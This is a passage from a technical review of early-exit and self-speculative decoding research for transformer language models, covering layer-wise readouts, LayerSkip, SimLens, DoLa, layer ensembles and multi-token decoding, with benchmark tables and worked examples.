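The study's appendix lists scores for 19 models. Excluding Llama 2, 15 of them had not been adapted for early exit, and 14 of those scored below Llama 2's 0.52, including Google's Gemma 3 (0.42) and the 8-billion-parameter Ministral 3 (0.44). This is the main evidence for diminishing returns, and it depends heavily on a single older model as the baseline. Within the Qwen family, the score rose with each generation, from 0.36 for Qwen2 to 0.41 for Qwen2.5 and 0.51 for Qwen3.

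GPT-OSS-20B also scored higher than the two listed models whose developers had trained them to predict from intermediate layers (0.54 and 0.56). A measure of suitability for early exit should probably have ranked those two first.

Wei and colleagues also compared three architectures, using one model for each: Qwen3-8B for ordinary "dense" transformers, Qwen3-30B-A3B for mixture-of-experts models, and Mamba-Codestral-7B for state-space models. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has many feed-forward networks, called experts, and a small router selects a few of them for each token. The layer still adds its output to the residual stream, so the logit lens applies unchanged. The dense model ranked first, the mixture-of-experts model second and the state-space model last.

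Wei and colleagues suggest that experts shift decisions to deeper layers and that state-space layers depend more tightly on one another. But their own list contradicts the ranking, since the highest-scoring model, GPT-OSS-20B, is a mixture-of-experts model. Llama 4 Scout, also a mixture-of-experts model, scored 0.47, slightly above the dense Llama 3 8B at 0.46. A Mamba2 model with 7 billion parameters scored 0.48, more than most of the dense models. If Llama 3 8B had represented dense transformers and GPT-OSS-20B mixture-of-experts models, dense transformers would have ranked last. The three chosen models also differ in size and training, so comparing them provides little evidence about the effect of architecture.

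### What the upper half of the network does

In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) used interventions to study how models use their depth. They worked mainly with Llama 3.1 70B on ten GSM8K problems and repeated the main tests on other Llama models and on Qwen3 models.

They first compared each layer's update with the residual stream it is added to. A negative cosine similarity between the two means that the layer partly erases what is in the stream, and a positive one means that it strengthens it. After the first few layers, most layers in the lower half of the model partly erased the stream's contents. Around the middle, the sign changed abruptly and the updates became much smaller relative to the stream, except in the last few layers. The logit lens predictions also began to approach the final distribution near the middle.

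They then skipped one layer at a time and measured how much this changed the computation in later layers and the output. Skipping a layer in the upper half had little effect on what later layers added, but it changed the current prediction about as much as skipping a lower layer did. They also tried skipping the layer only up to some position in the text and measured the effect on the tokens after that position. Skipping layers in the upper half this way had almost no effect, except for a few at the very top.

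The upper layers thus mostly refine the prediction at their own position, largely independently of one another. If later tokens depend little on what these layers compute at earlier positions, approximating the layers' keys and values during early exit should do little harm, as CALM found in a small T5. But the current token's prediction still depends on these layers. The experiment also removed only one layer at a time, whereas early exit removes all the layers above the exit point.

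Early exit saves the most computation if easy tokens need fewer layers than hard ones. Csordás and colleagues found no sign that models use more layers on harder problems. Averaged over 20 examples per level, the layers that mattered for later tokens were at the same depth for easy and hard mathematics problems, and for questions with few and many reasoning steps. Gupta and colleagues found that predictions of determiners settle at far earlier layers than predictions of nouns and verbs. The two results are compatible because Gupta and colleagues compared single tokens, and a hard problem can contain many easy tokens.

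*Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-2 and Pythia models on a relational reasoning task while preserving their general language ability. It found that the models did not reach plausible predictions earlier on easier problems, though they did begin combining information in earlier layers. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) removed layers from several models and found that which layers mattered most depended on the test. The lower layers mattered most for the likelihood of text and for retrieval, while reasoning and generation needed the middle and upper ones.

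### Model size and training stage

Wei and colleagues found that larger models in the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Llama 4 families usually scored higher. They concluded that early exit remains promising for dense transformers with more than 20 billion parameters. Larger models usually have more layers, and the extra ones may be redundant.

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, found a different result for Qwen2.5. They used three measures of where refinement begins: where layers switch from erasing to strengthening, where the logit lens's KL divergence from the output falls to half its maximum, and where the lens's top five tokens first overlap with the final top five by more than 30%. The table gives these depths as shares of the network for the instruction-tuned models on GSM8K.

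| Parameters | Layers | Start of strengthening | KL divergence halved | Top-five overlap above 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 28 | 75% | 82% | 86% |
| 7 billion | 28 | 75% | 93% | 96% |
| 14 billion | 48 | 69% | 88% | 96% |
| 32 billion | 64 | 73% | 92% | 95% |

By the first measure, large and small models refine their predictions over about the same share of their layers. By the other two, larger models' readouts approach the output somewhat later, which would leave less room for early exit. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the logit-lens measures are unstable. For one 1.5-billion-parameter model, the KL measure put the transition at 7% of the depth on GSM8K and 75% on another dataset. Still, the late overlap in the table, which doesn't rely on the cosine similarity of logits, supports the finding that direct readouts of recent models settle late.

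A comparison of two Qwen2.5 models also suggests that the share stays roughly constant. Csordás and colleagues trained linear maps to predict the hidden states of the 14-billion-parameter model from those of the 1.5-billion one, for every pair of layers. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, as if the larger model did the same computation in smaller steps. They tested only this pair, and size doesn't determine how a model uses its depth. Qwen3-32B, unlike the smaller Qwen3 models, seemed to use all its layers. Its early layers worked largely independently, and the model began to combine information across positions only around layer 40.

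Wei and colleagues compared pretraining checkpoints of Pythia 12B. Early in training, a layer's similarity to the final layer rose almost linearly with depth. At the last checkpoint, similarity stayed low through the middle layers and rose only near the top. They infer that further training concentrates decisions in the last layers and makes early exit less reliable.

The inference has two weaknesses. A barely trained model makes crude predictions, which a middle layer can match easily, so a decline in similarity doesn't mean the middle layers have become worse at predicting. Belrose and colleagues also found that the format of the hidden states changes between layers in the fully trained Pythia 12B, so the similarity may be low partly because the unembedding can't decode the middle layers' format. Applying a tuned lens to each checkpoint could separate the two explanations.

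The evidence on instruction tuning is also limited. In Qwen3-4B, logits approached their final values in later layers in the instruction-tuned version than in the base version, but this delay may not be general. Hu and colleagues found no clear difference between base models, instruction-tuned models and models trained for long written reasoning at four sizes of Qwen2.5. Csordás and colleagues found the same division into two halves in Llama 3.1 70B before and after instruction tuning.

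### Two tokens through the upper layers

If middle layers contain answers that the unembedding can't decode, the model's own upper layers might convert them into a form it can. *SimLens* (Ma, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea for questions with a one-token answer, such as "A" or "yes". It runs the whole prompt up to some layer, then passes the hidden states of only two tokens through the remaining layers: the start token, which precedes the text, and the last token of the prompt, where the model gives its answer. For a 200-token prompt and an exit after layer 16 of 32, the total computation is about 51% of a full run.

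Many attention heads give most of their weight to the start token, even though it contains no information about the question. Without it, average accuracy fell by 10.7 percentage points, and in one case from 51.2% to 13.2%.

The main tests used LLaMA-7B and Vicuna-7B on ARC (school science questions), BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) and HeadQA (healthcare questions). Ma and colleagues first lightly fine-tuned the models for these tasks. At its best layer, SimLens had an average accuracy of 68.4%, compared with 25.2% for the logit lens at the same layer.

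That gap exaggerates the gain. In LLaMA-7B on BoolQ, the direct reading was right 0% of the time at layer 16, although guessing between "yes" and "no" should give about 50%. The reading had to rank the answer above the entire vocabulary, so its failure shows that the layer wasn't in the output format. The layer may still have favored one of the two answers over the other. On Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, SimLens's accuracy at its best layer was within −1.1 to +0.7 percentage points of the logit lens's at its best layer. SimLens's advantage there was at earlier layers, such as layer 21 of Qwen2.5-7B, where it was 39.6 points more accurate on ARC.

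A correct SimLens answer shows that the model no longer needs the rest of the prompt, but not that the intermediate layer had already chosen the answer, since the upper layers still process the two remaining tokens. On ARC, LLaMA-7B was at chance when SimLens removed the other tokens after layer 12, but reached 65.5% when it removed them after layer 16 and 70.3% after layer 20. The last position therefore gathers most of the information it needs around the middle of the network. This fits Csordás and colleagues' account, in which the lower half of the network collects information and the upper half turns it into a prediction.

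Ma and colleagues trained a linear map for each monitored layer to imitate SimLens. They discard the other tokens and exit when the resulting distribution has low entropy. On the same three tasks, the average speedup for LLaMA-7B and Vicuna-7B was 1.15× at the most accurate settings and 1.40× when accuracy could fall by up to 1 percentage point. In the second case, speedups ranged from 0.97×, a slight slowdown, to 1.73×. All these figures are based on estimated computation, not measured running times. Ma and colleagues show no speedup for longer outputs, because each additional token would need upper-layer keys and values for the whole prompt.

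### Cheaper checks and cheaper layers

Checking confidence can use up much of the compute that an early exit saves. In Llama 2 7B, the unembedding has 32,000 rows of 4,096 numbers, about 131 million in total, and a layer has about 202 million weights, so computing all the logits takes roughly two thirds as much compute as running another layer. Llama 3 8B has a vocabulary four times as large, so computing all its logits takes more compute than running two layers.

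*WAVE* (Kim, Lee and Kim, ICML 2026) reduces the computation needed to check for exits, without gradient-based training. A brief calibration determines a range of layers in which exits are worthwhile, and the method checks only those layers. At the first layer of the range, it selects a small subset of the vocabulary, and later checks score only those tokens. This reduces the computation per check by 87%, which in Llama 2 7B would bring it below a tenth of a layer's computation.

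WAVE made text generation with Llama 2 7B up to 1.4 times as fast on average while preserving output quality. Llama 2 was among the more favorable models in the oracle tests, so the result doesn't show that newer models would gain as much. The method also relies on the right token already being in the subset when the range begins. In Qwen2.5, the top five tokens overlap little with the final five until near the end of the network, so the range might have to start very late or the subset might have to be large.

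Shen and Zou (2026), in *River-LLM*, also avoid training, but they run exiting tokens through compressed copies of the upper layers, with 4-bit weights, instead of skipping those layers. The copies run about 2.4 times as fast as the originals and also produce the keys and values that later tokens need. The measured speedup for four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters was between 1.53× and 2.16× on GSM8K, the harder mathematics problems of MATH, and HumanEval.

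Compressing every layer is the natural comparison. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K with two compression methods, HQQ and AWQ.

| Version | Tokens per second | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 25.3 | 78.2% |
| HQQ, all layers | 47.5 | 69.8% |
| HQQ, after exit only | 45.0 | 74.4% |
| AWQ, all layers | 48.1 | 76.2% |
| AWQ, after exit only | 46.9 | 77.3% |

With HQQ compression, tokens left the original layers after an average of about three of the 32, so nearly all the speedup comes from compression. Running the first few layers at full precision preserves some accuracy, but only 1.1 percentage points with AWQ, the better compression method.

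## Training early layers to predict, and combining predictions from several layers

Ordinary training compares a model's predictions with the text only at the top layer, which may be one reason why so few layers can be skipped in recent open models. Some researchers therefore train the lower layers to predict as well. Others combine the readouts of several layers, or run the top layers more often than the rest. Each approach relies on a different assumption about what the intermediate layers contain.

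### LayerSkip

In *LayerSkip*, Elhoushi, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) began by reading predictions from the layers of the original Llama 7B while it completed a Python function. On average, a token needed 23.45 of the 32 layers, so even a perfect exit rule could have saved only about 26% of the computation. The word "for", which opens a loop and seems easy to predict, needed all 32. At another position, "range" ranked first as early as layer 7, lost first place between layers 22 and 26, and then regained it.

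LayerSkip changes training in two ways. The first is layer dropout, which skips layers at random:

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + M(ℓ) f(ℓ)

where f(ℓ) is everything that layer ℓ adds, and M(ℓ) is 0 with probability p(ℓ) and 1 otherwise. With layers numbered from 1 to L, the probability is

p(ℓ) = p_max (2^((ℓ−1)/(L−1)) − 1)

For Llama 2 7B, p_max was 0.1, so training never skipped the first layer, skipped layer 16 about 4% of the time and skipped the top layer 10% of the time. Skipping the upper layers more often makes the model less dependent on them.

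The second change adds a next-token loss at intermediate layers, all of which share the model's final normalization and unembedding. The losses of higher layers get more weight, as in CALM's training for T5. In Llama 2 7B, the top layer's loss has about five times the weight of layer 16's. Applying every layer's loss at every step slowed training and made the top layer less accurate, so LayerSkip applies the loss to only a few layers at a time.

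Elhoushi and colleagues continued the training of four Llama models in this way. The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia.

| Model | Middle layer, before → after | Last layer, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 1,900 → 8.12 | 4.32 → 4.30 |
| Llama 2 13B | 507 → 10.5 | 3.97 → 3.98 |
| Llama 3 8B | 110,000 → 12.2 | 5.63 → 5.38 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 218,000 → 22.1 | 8.52 → 8.38 |

Llama 3 models have a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so giving every token the same probability would result in a perplexity of about 128,000. Predictions read directly from the middle layer of the original Llama 3.2 1B have an even higher perplexity. After the extra training, that layer gives usable predictions, but the Llama 3 models' final-layer performance suffered. Llama 3 8B's MMLU score fell from 66.5% to 60.5%, although its perplexity improved.

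A layer with very high perplexity can still contain useful information. The middle layer of the original Llama 2 13B answered 49.2% of MMLU's multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 55.2% for the top layer. But on NaturalQuestions, where the model has to write the answer, the middle layer was right 0.6% of the time and the top layer 31.5%. LayerSkip raised the middle layer's NaturalQuestions score to only 4.4%.

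Elhoushi and colleagues also trained a 24-layer model with 1.5 billion parameters from scratch on about 26, 52 and 105 billion tokens. With ordinary training, more text lowered perplexity on code at the last layer but raised it sharply at the middle layer. Layer dropout reduced this rise, and the loss at intermediate layers prevented it. Wei and colleagues saw the middle layers of Pythia 12B grow less similar to the top during training, and the LayerSkip experiment shows that this drift is avoidable.

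### A draft-and-verify step

Even after LayerSkip training, exiting early produces poor text. When Llama 2 7B summarized news articles with only its first eight layers, it scored 0.012 on ROUGE-2, which counts pairs of words shared with a reference summary. The full original model scored 0.079. Elhoushi and colleagues therefore use self-speculative decoding, in which the early layers only draft tokens and the remaining layers check them.

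*Characterizing self-speculative decoding approaches for accelerating LLMs* (Ha, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) illustrates one such step with a story that begins "Once upon a time there". Suppose the first eight layers of a 32-layer model draft "lived", "a" and "tall". The full model then computes its own top token at each position.

| Text so far | Draft | Full model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
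| … there | lived | lived | Keep "lived" |
| … there lived | a | a | Keep "a" |
| … there lived a | tall | small | Write "small" instead |
| … there lived a tall | (none) | boy | Discard, because it depends on "tall" |

The step adds "lived a small" to the story. Drafting runs the first eight layers three times, which makes 24 layers in sequence. To check the draft, the model runs "tall" through the first eight layers and then runs all four positions through the other 24 at once. It reuses the keys and values from drafting, so it does not repeat the lower layers for the other positions. The total is 56 layers in sequence, compared with 96 for three tokens of ordinary decoding. A layer takes about as long for four tokens as for one, because loading the weights takes most of the time.

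If the model always outputs its top-ranked token, drafting doesn't change the output. The model keeps a drafted token only if it ranks that token first after the same preceding text. At the first mismatch, it outputs its own top-ranked token and discards the rest of the draft.

If the model samples its tokens instead, checking for an exact match is not enough. Let q(x) be the draft probability of token x and p(x) the full model's. As Suleymanzade, McLeish and colleagues (2026), in *Looped Models are Fast Multi-Token Predictors*, describe the standard rule, the model accepts x with probability

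min(1, p(x)/q(x))

After a rejection, it draws a replacement with probabilities proportional to max(0, p − q).

In the toy model, the early readout gives "Paris" 0.19, "Rome" 0.51 and "the" 0.31, and the final probabilities are 0.79, 0.04 and 0.18. The model accepts every draft of "Paris", so it outputs "Paris" from accepted drafts with probability 0.19. It accepts "Rome" and "the" just often enough to output them with their final probabilities of 0.04 and 0.18. It rejects the other 60% of drafts and always replaces them with "Paris", the only token whose final probability is higher than its early one. The total probability of "Paris" is therefore 0.19 + 0.60 = 0.79, the same as in the full model.

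The speed of self-speculative decoding with LayerSkip thus depends on how often early predictions are *aligned*, but in principle its output does not. In practice, checking several tokens at once can change how numbers are rounded, which occasionally changes a token. When Suleymanzade and colleagues tested serving many requests at once, they eliminated such differences by using computations whose rounding doesn't depend on how many tokens the model processes together.

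The guarantee also applies to the model after LayerSkip training, which may differ from the original. On TOPv2, a task of converting requests into structured commands, an ordinarily fine-tuned model produced exactly the right output in 85.9% of cases. The LayerSkip version scored 82.9% whether it drafted from layer 6, 12 or 18. Drafting did not change the accuracy, but the training had lowered it by 3 percentage points.

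Self-speculative decoding made summarization and programming 1.34 to 1.86 times as fast for the Llama 2 models with continued training. The speedup reached 2.16 times for a 7-billion-parameter model trained from scratch with LayerSkip.

### The same Llama with and without early training

A November 2026 comparison by Suleymanzade and colleagues helps show what such training changes inside a model. They tested Llama 3.2 1B and its LayerSkip version, which have the same architecture and vocabulary. For each layer, they trained a linear map to predict the next token in the text, passing the map's output through the model's own frozen normalization and unembedding. They trained other maps to predict the tokens two and three positions ahead.

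The LayerSkip version predicted the next token more accurately from every intermediate layer on all five sets of mathematics, programming and reasoning texts, by up to 22 percentage points. At the last layer, the original was at least as accurate. The LayerSkip version also predicted the second and third tokens ahead more accurately from intermediate layers, but by a smaller margin, and on one programming set it had no advantage for the third token.

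Since a trained map can correct a change of coordinates, this experiment measures what can be recovered from each layer. The fall in direct perplexity from 218,000 to 22.1 shows that the middle layer's predictions also became far better aligned with the output format. LayerSkip therefore converted existing predictions into that format and also made more information about upcoming tokens available to a linear map.

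These results mean that the depth at which a prediction becomes readable depends partly on training. Two models with the same architecture can give very different readouts, so a difference between two model families is weak evidence about architecture unless their training was similar. The LayerSkip version was also trained on more text and with layer dropout, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of the per-layer loss. The experiment with the 1.5-billion-parameter model is better evidence for that effect because it tested the loss and the dropout separately.

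Early layers that predict better are also better at drafting tokens. Suleymanzade and colleagues trained adapters on the first four of a model's 16 layers to draft a block of tokens at once. With verification, this made the original model 2.5 to 3.0 times as fast on two mathematics sets, and the LayerSkip version 3.5 to 4.0 times as fast.

A looped version of Llama 3.2 did better still. It drafted with one pass through its loop, which took 7% of its usual layer computations, and reached 4.9× and 5.8×. That single pass uses all the loop's weights and attends to keys and values from the final pass over the earlier text. Even without adapters, reading those deeper keys and values raised the share of tokens on which one pass agreed with the full model from 41% to 70% in Huginn. In Ouro, where the first pass needs training to use them, the share fell from 88% to 33%. A shallow prediction can therefore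 be good if it uses deep representations of the earlier text, as in SEED and Kim's Sequential model.

### Five ways to draft

At ICML 2026, Ha and colleagues compared five self-speculative methods, some of which draft without using an early layer's readout. SWIFT and Draft & Verify skip selected attention and feed-forward modules throughout the model but still run to its final layer. They assume that the residual stream remains usable without those modules' contributions, but they don't need any intermediate layer to be readable. LayerSkip exits at a fixed layer, while DEL chooses an exit layer for each round. Kangaroo exits after only two to six layers and passes the state through a trained adapter, so the prediction must be recoverable at that point but doesn't have to be aligned.

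The table gives results for LayerSkip-trained Llama 2 models on programming problems. The speedups are ratios of average throughput.

| Method | Layers used to draft (70B) | Drafts accepted (70B) | Speedup, 7B | Speedup, 13B | Speedup, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWIFT | 53% | 98% | 1.10× | 1.04× | 1.30× |
| Draft & Verify | 49% | 88% | 1.05× | 1.12× | 1.48× |
| LayerSkip | 10% | 46% | 1.60× | 1.49× | 1.91× |
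| DEL | 12% | 65% | 1.86× | 1.65× | 2.09× |
| Kangaroo | 8% | 69% | 1.73× | 1.75× | 2.67× |

Ha and colleagues conclude that throughput depends more on how much computation drafting takes than on the share of drafts accepted. The early-exit methods also spend less time on verification because they can reuse the lower layers' computations. But when two methods use similar amounts of computation for drafting, the acceptance rate still matters a lot. For example, Kangaroo and LayerSkip draft with about the same share of the 70-billion-parameter model, but Kangaroo is much faster.

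DEL reached speedups of up to 5.9× on a few problems. In these cases the model was repeating a single token without stopping, which one layer can predict easily, so the figure is weak evidence of how much DEL speeds up useful text.

### DoLa

Drafting uses an early prediction as a quick guess at the final one. In *DoLa*, Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023) instead subtract the early prediction from the final one. They assume that an early layer often gives a high probability to a plausible but wrong word, and that later layers add the relevant fact. In their example about the capital of Washington State, "Seattle" has a high probability at every layer, while the probability of "Olympia" rises only in the upper ones.

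DoLa scores a token x as

F(x) = log q_N(x) − log q_M(x)

where q_N is the final distribution and q_M the logit lens readout at an earlier layer M. At every step, it chooses M as the candidate layer whose distribution differs most from the final one, measured by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the KL divergence. It excludes any token whose final probability is less than a tenth of the highest, and applies softmax to the remaining scores.

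Suppose the probabilities are as follows.

| Token | Early layer | Last layer | Ratio | F(x) | DoLa probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.9 | −0.11 | 0.10 |
| Olympia | 0.05 | 0.40 | 8 | 2.08 | 0.90 |
| Tacoma | 0.001 | 0.02 | 20 | 3.00 | 0 |

Ordinary decoding would choose "Seattle", but DoLa chooses "Olympia". The cutoff here, 0.045, excludes "Tacoma", which DoLa would otherwise choose because its tiny probability grew by the largest factor.

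Chuang and colleagues tested DoLa on the original LLaMA models. For TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, they used a fine-tuned GPT-3 to judge whether the written answers were truthful and informative.

| LLaMA model | Truthful and informative | "I have no comment" | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 26.9% → 40.8% | 2.9% → 0.6% | 10.8% → 10.5% |
| 13B | 32.4% → 44.6% | 6.7% → 2.1% | 16.7% → 18.0% |
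| 33B | 31.7% → 49.1% | 38.1% → 8.2% | 33.8% → 35.5% |
| 65B | 34.8% → 49.2% | 19.1% → 4.8% | 51.2% → 54.0% |

DoLa increased decoding time by only 1% to 8%. The combined score can rise even when answers don't become more truthful. In the 33-billion-parameter model, the share of truthful answers fell from 62.5% to 56.4%, but the combined score rose because the model declined to comment far less often.

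It is also unclear whether DoLa's gains come from facts that emerge in late layers. On a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, DoLa raised LLaMA-7B's score from 40.6 to 63.8. Always subtracting the predictions read from the word embeddings, which no layer has processed yet, raised it to 61.7. Those embeddings contain only the current token, so their predictions can reflect at most which words tend to follow it. The scoring method also mattered, since DoLa reached only 52.2 with the final softmax in place.

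The unembedding must also be able to decode the intermediate layers. The layer whose readout differs most from the output may just be the one that the unembedding decodes worst. If its readout is nearly uniform, like those in the lower half of Llama 2, subtracting it barely changes the ranking of the remaining tokens. Chuang and colleagues exclude the embedding layer in MPT-7B because the model's embedding and unembedding matrices are tied, so that layer's readout would repeat the input.

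DoLa raised MPT-7B's combined TruthfulQA score from 26.6% to 46.0%, but it lowered GPT-2 Medium's accuracy from 41.0% to 22.2% on a test of choosing the factual continuation of a news text. Chuang and colleagues suspect that small models contain too little factual knowledge for it to differ between layers.

Sun and colleagues later adapted DoLa to Flan-T5 and found it unreliable there. They measured large changes in the rank of words such as "lacking" between the lower decoder layers. This may explain the unreliability, because the choice of layer could greatly change how much the subtraction favors such a word.

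### When later layers make the answer worse

Later layers can make a prediction less accurate. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave language models prompts containing either correctly or incorrectly answered examples and decoded predictions from the intermediate layers. In the early layers, the models behaved similarly with both kinds of prompt. Their behavior diverged at a "critical layer", and with incorrect examples, accuracy fell progressively through the layers above it. Halawi and colleagues call this overthinking. Belrose and colleagues found the same pattern in BLOOM and GPT-Neo using the tuned lens.

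Halawi and colleagues trace part of the effect to attention heads in late layers, which attend to the false answers in the examples and copy them. Disabling these heads reduced overthinking, which is causal evidence that the late layers use the false examples.

The model is doing what its training rewards, even though the name suggests a malfunction. After a series of wrong answers, another wrong answer may well be the most likely continuation. The last layer may therefore predict the text better than the intermediate layers, even though they give the correct answer more often.

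Exiting early would help with such prompts, while DoLa could make the false answer more likely. Suppose an early layer gives the true answer a probability of 0.6 and the false one 0.3, and the last layer reverses these numbers. The ratio of last-layer to early-layer probability is then 0.5 for the true answer and 2 for the false one. After normalizing over these two answers, DoLa would raise the false answer's probability from 0.6 to 0.8. Early exit relies here on the intermediate prediction already being right, and DoLa relies on the later changes improving it, but neither is true for every prompt.

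### Averaging the last few layers

An ensemble makes a compromise between early and late predictions. Luo and Specia (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Mixture-of-Depths Ensemble*, average the logits of the last k layers during fine-tuning and afterwards:

logits = g₁ℓ₁ + g₂ℓ₂ + … + g_kℓ_k

where ℓ₁ to ℓ_k are the logits of those layers. A small trained router computes the weights g from the hidden state just below them, and the weights add up to 1. Each layer gets its own trainable normalization, and an additional loss pulls the lower layers' predictions toward the last layer's.

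The toy model shows how an ensemble differs from DoLa. Ignoring normalization, an ensemble includes only part of what the last layer adds to the logits, while DoLa ranks tokens by that addition alone.

| Method | Logits for (Paris, Rome, the) | Probability of "Paris" |
|---|---|---|
| Early layer alone | (1, 2, 1.5) | 0.19 |
| Equal average of both layers | (2.5, 1.5, 2) | 0.51 |
| Last layer, as usual | (4, 1, 2.5) | 0.79 |
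| DoLa | (3, excluded, 1) | 0.88 |

Averaging therefore helps only if the last layers sometimes change the prediction too much, and if the layers below are aligned or training can align them. Luo and Specia's gains were small. Adding the ensemble to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains small added matrices, raised LLaMA3-8B's average accuracy on seven sets of arithmetic problems from 77.2% to 77.6%. When they omitted LoRA from the last three layers, adding the ensemble raised accuracy from 76.4% to 76.9%, with only 0.04% more parameters.

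The router gave most of the weight to the last one or two layers, and ensembles of three or four layers worked best overall. Including more layers helped on easy science questions but hurt on GSM8K. This fits the pattern in recent models, where the right token rarely ranks first until the late layers.

Luo and Specia also fine-tuned the model to predict from one late layer at a time and found that different layers solved partly different problems. They take this as a sign that the layers complement one another. But two training runs on the same layer would probably also solve somewhat different problems, so the result needs that comparison as a control.

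### Several tokens from the last layers

In *Direct Multi-Token Decoding*, Luo, Wang and Yan (2025) generate several tokens per full run of the model, without reading predictions from an intermediate layer. They assume that the lower and middle layers can prepare information for several upcoming tokens, and that the top layers can then turn this information into tokens. In Qwen3-4B, all 36 layers run to produce the first token of a cycle. For each later token in the cycle, only the last eight layers run, taking the latest token's embedding as input and attending to their own keys and values from earlier positions.

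The lower 28 layers still need keys and values for the tokens that skipped them, so at the start of the next cycle the model runs those tokens through these layers together with the newest one. The total arithmetic is about the same as usual, but a three-token cycle runs 36 + 8 + 8 = 52 layers in sequence instead of 108, or 48% as many.

| Tokens per cycle | Layers run in sequence | Speedup | Average performance | GSM8K |
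|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (original) | 100% | 1× | 100% | 90.7% |
| 2 | 61% | 1.44× | 100.0% | 90.1% |
| 3 | 48% | 1.85× | 98.4% | 88.9% |
| 4 | 42% | 2.15× | 96.3% | 86.6% |
| 6 | 35% | not reported | 82.1% | 50.0% |

(The speedups are for one text at a time. With eight texts at once, four-token cycles gave 1.77×.)

Unlike SEED, which uses the top layers in a similar way, the method has no verification step, so any error stays in the text. Accuracy also fell on some tests, although the average doesn't show it. With two-token cycles, accuracy dropped from 92.2% to 89.7% on the harder science questions, but a rise from 65.7% to 70.1% on WinoGrande, a test of commonsense reasoning, offset the drop. That rise may come from the additional training data, because Luo and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 1.5 billion tokens and compared it with the original Qwen3-4B.

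Which layers the model reuses matters more than how many. With three-token cycles, reusing only the last four layers preserved 97.5% of the original performance, while reusing the first 16 without any top layers preserved 75.2%. The lower layers thus can't fully replace the top ones, even after fine-tuning. Larger models also kept more of their performance. With the last eight layers and three-token cycles, Qwen3-4B kept 98.4%, the 1.7-billion-parameter version 91.7% and the 0.6-billion-parameter version 72.6%. Luo and colleagues suggest that wider hidden states have more room for information about upcoming tokens.
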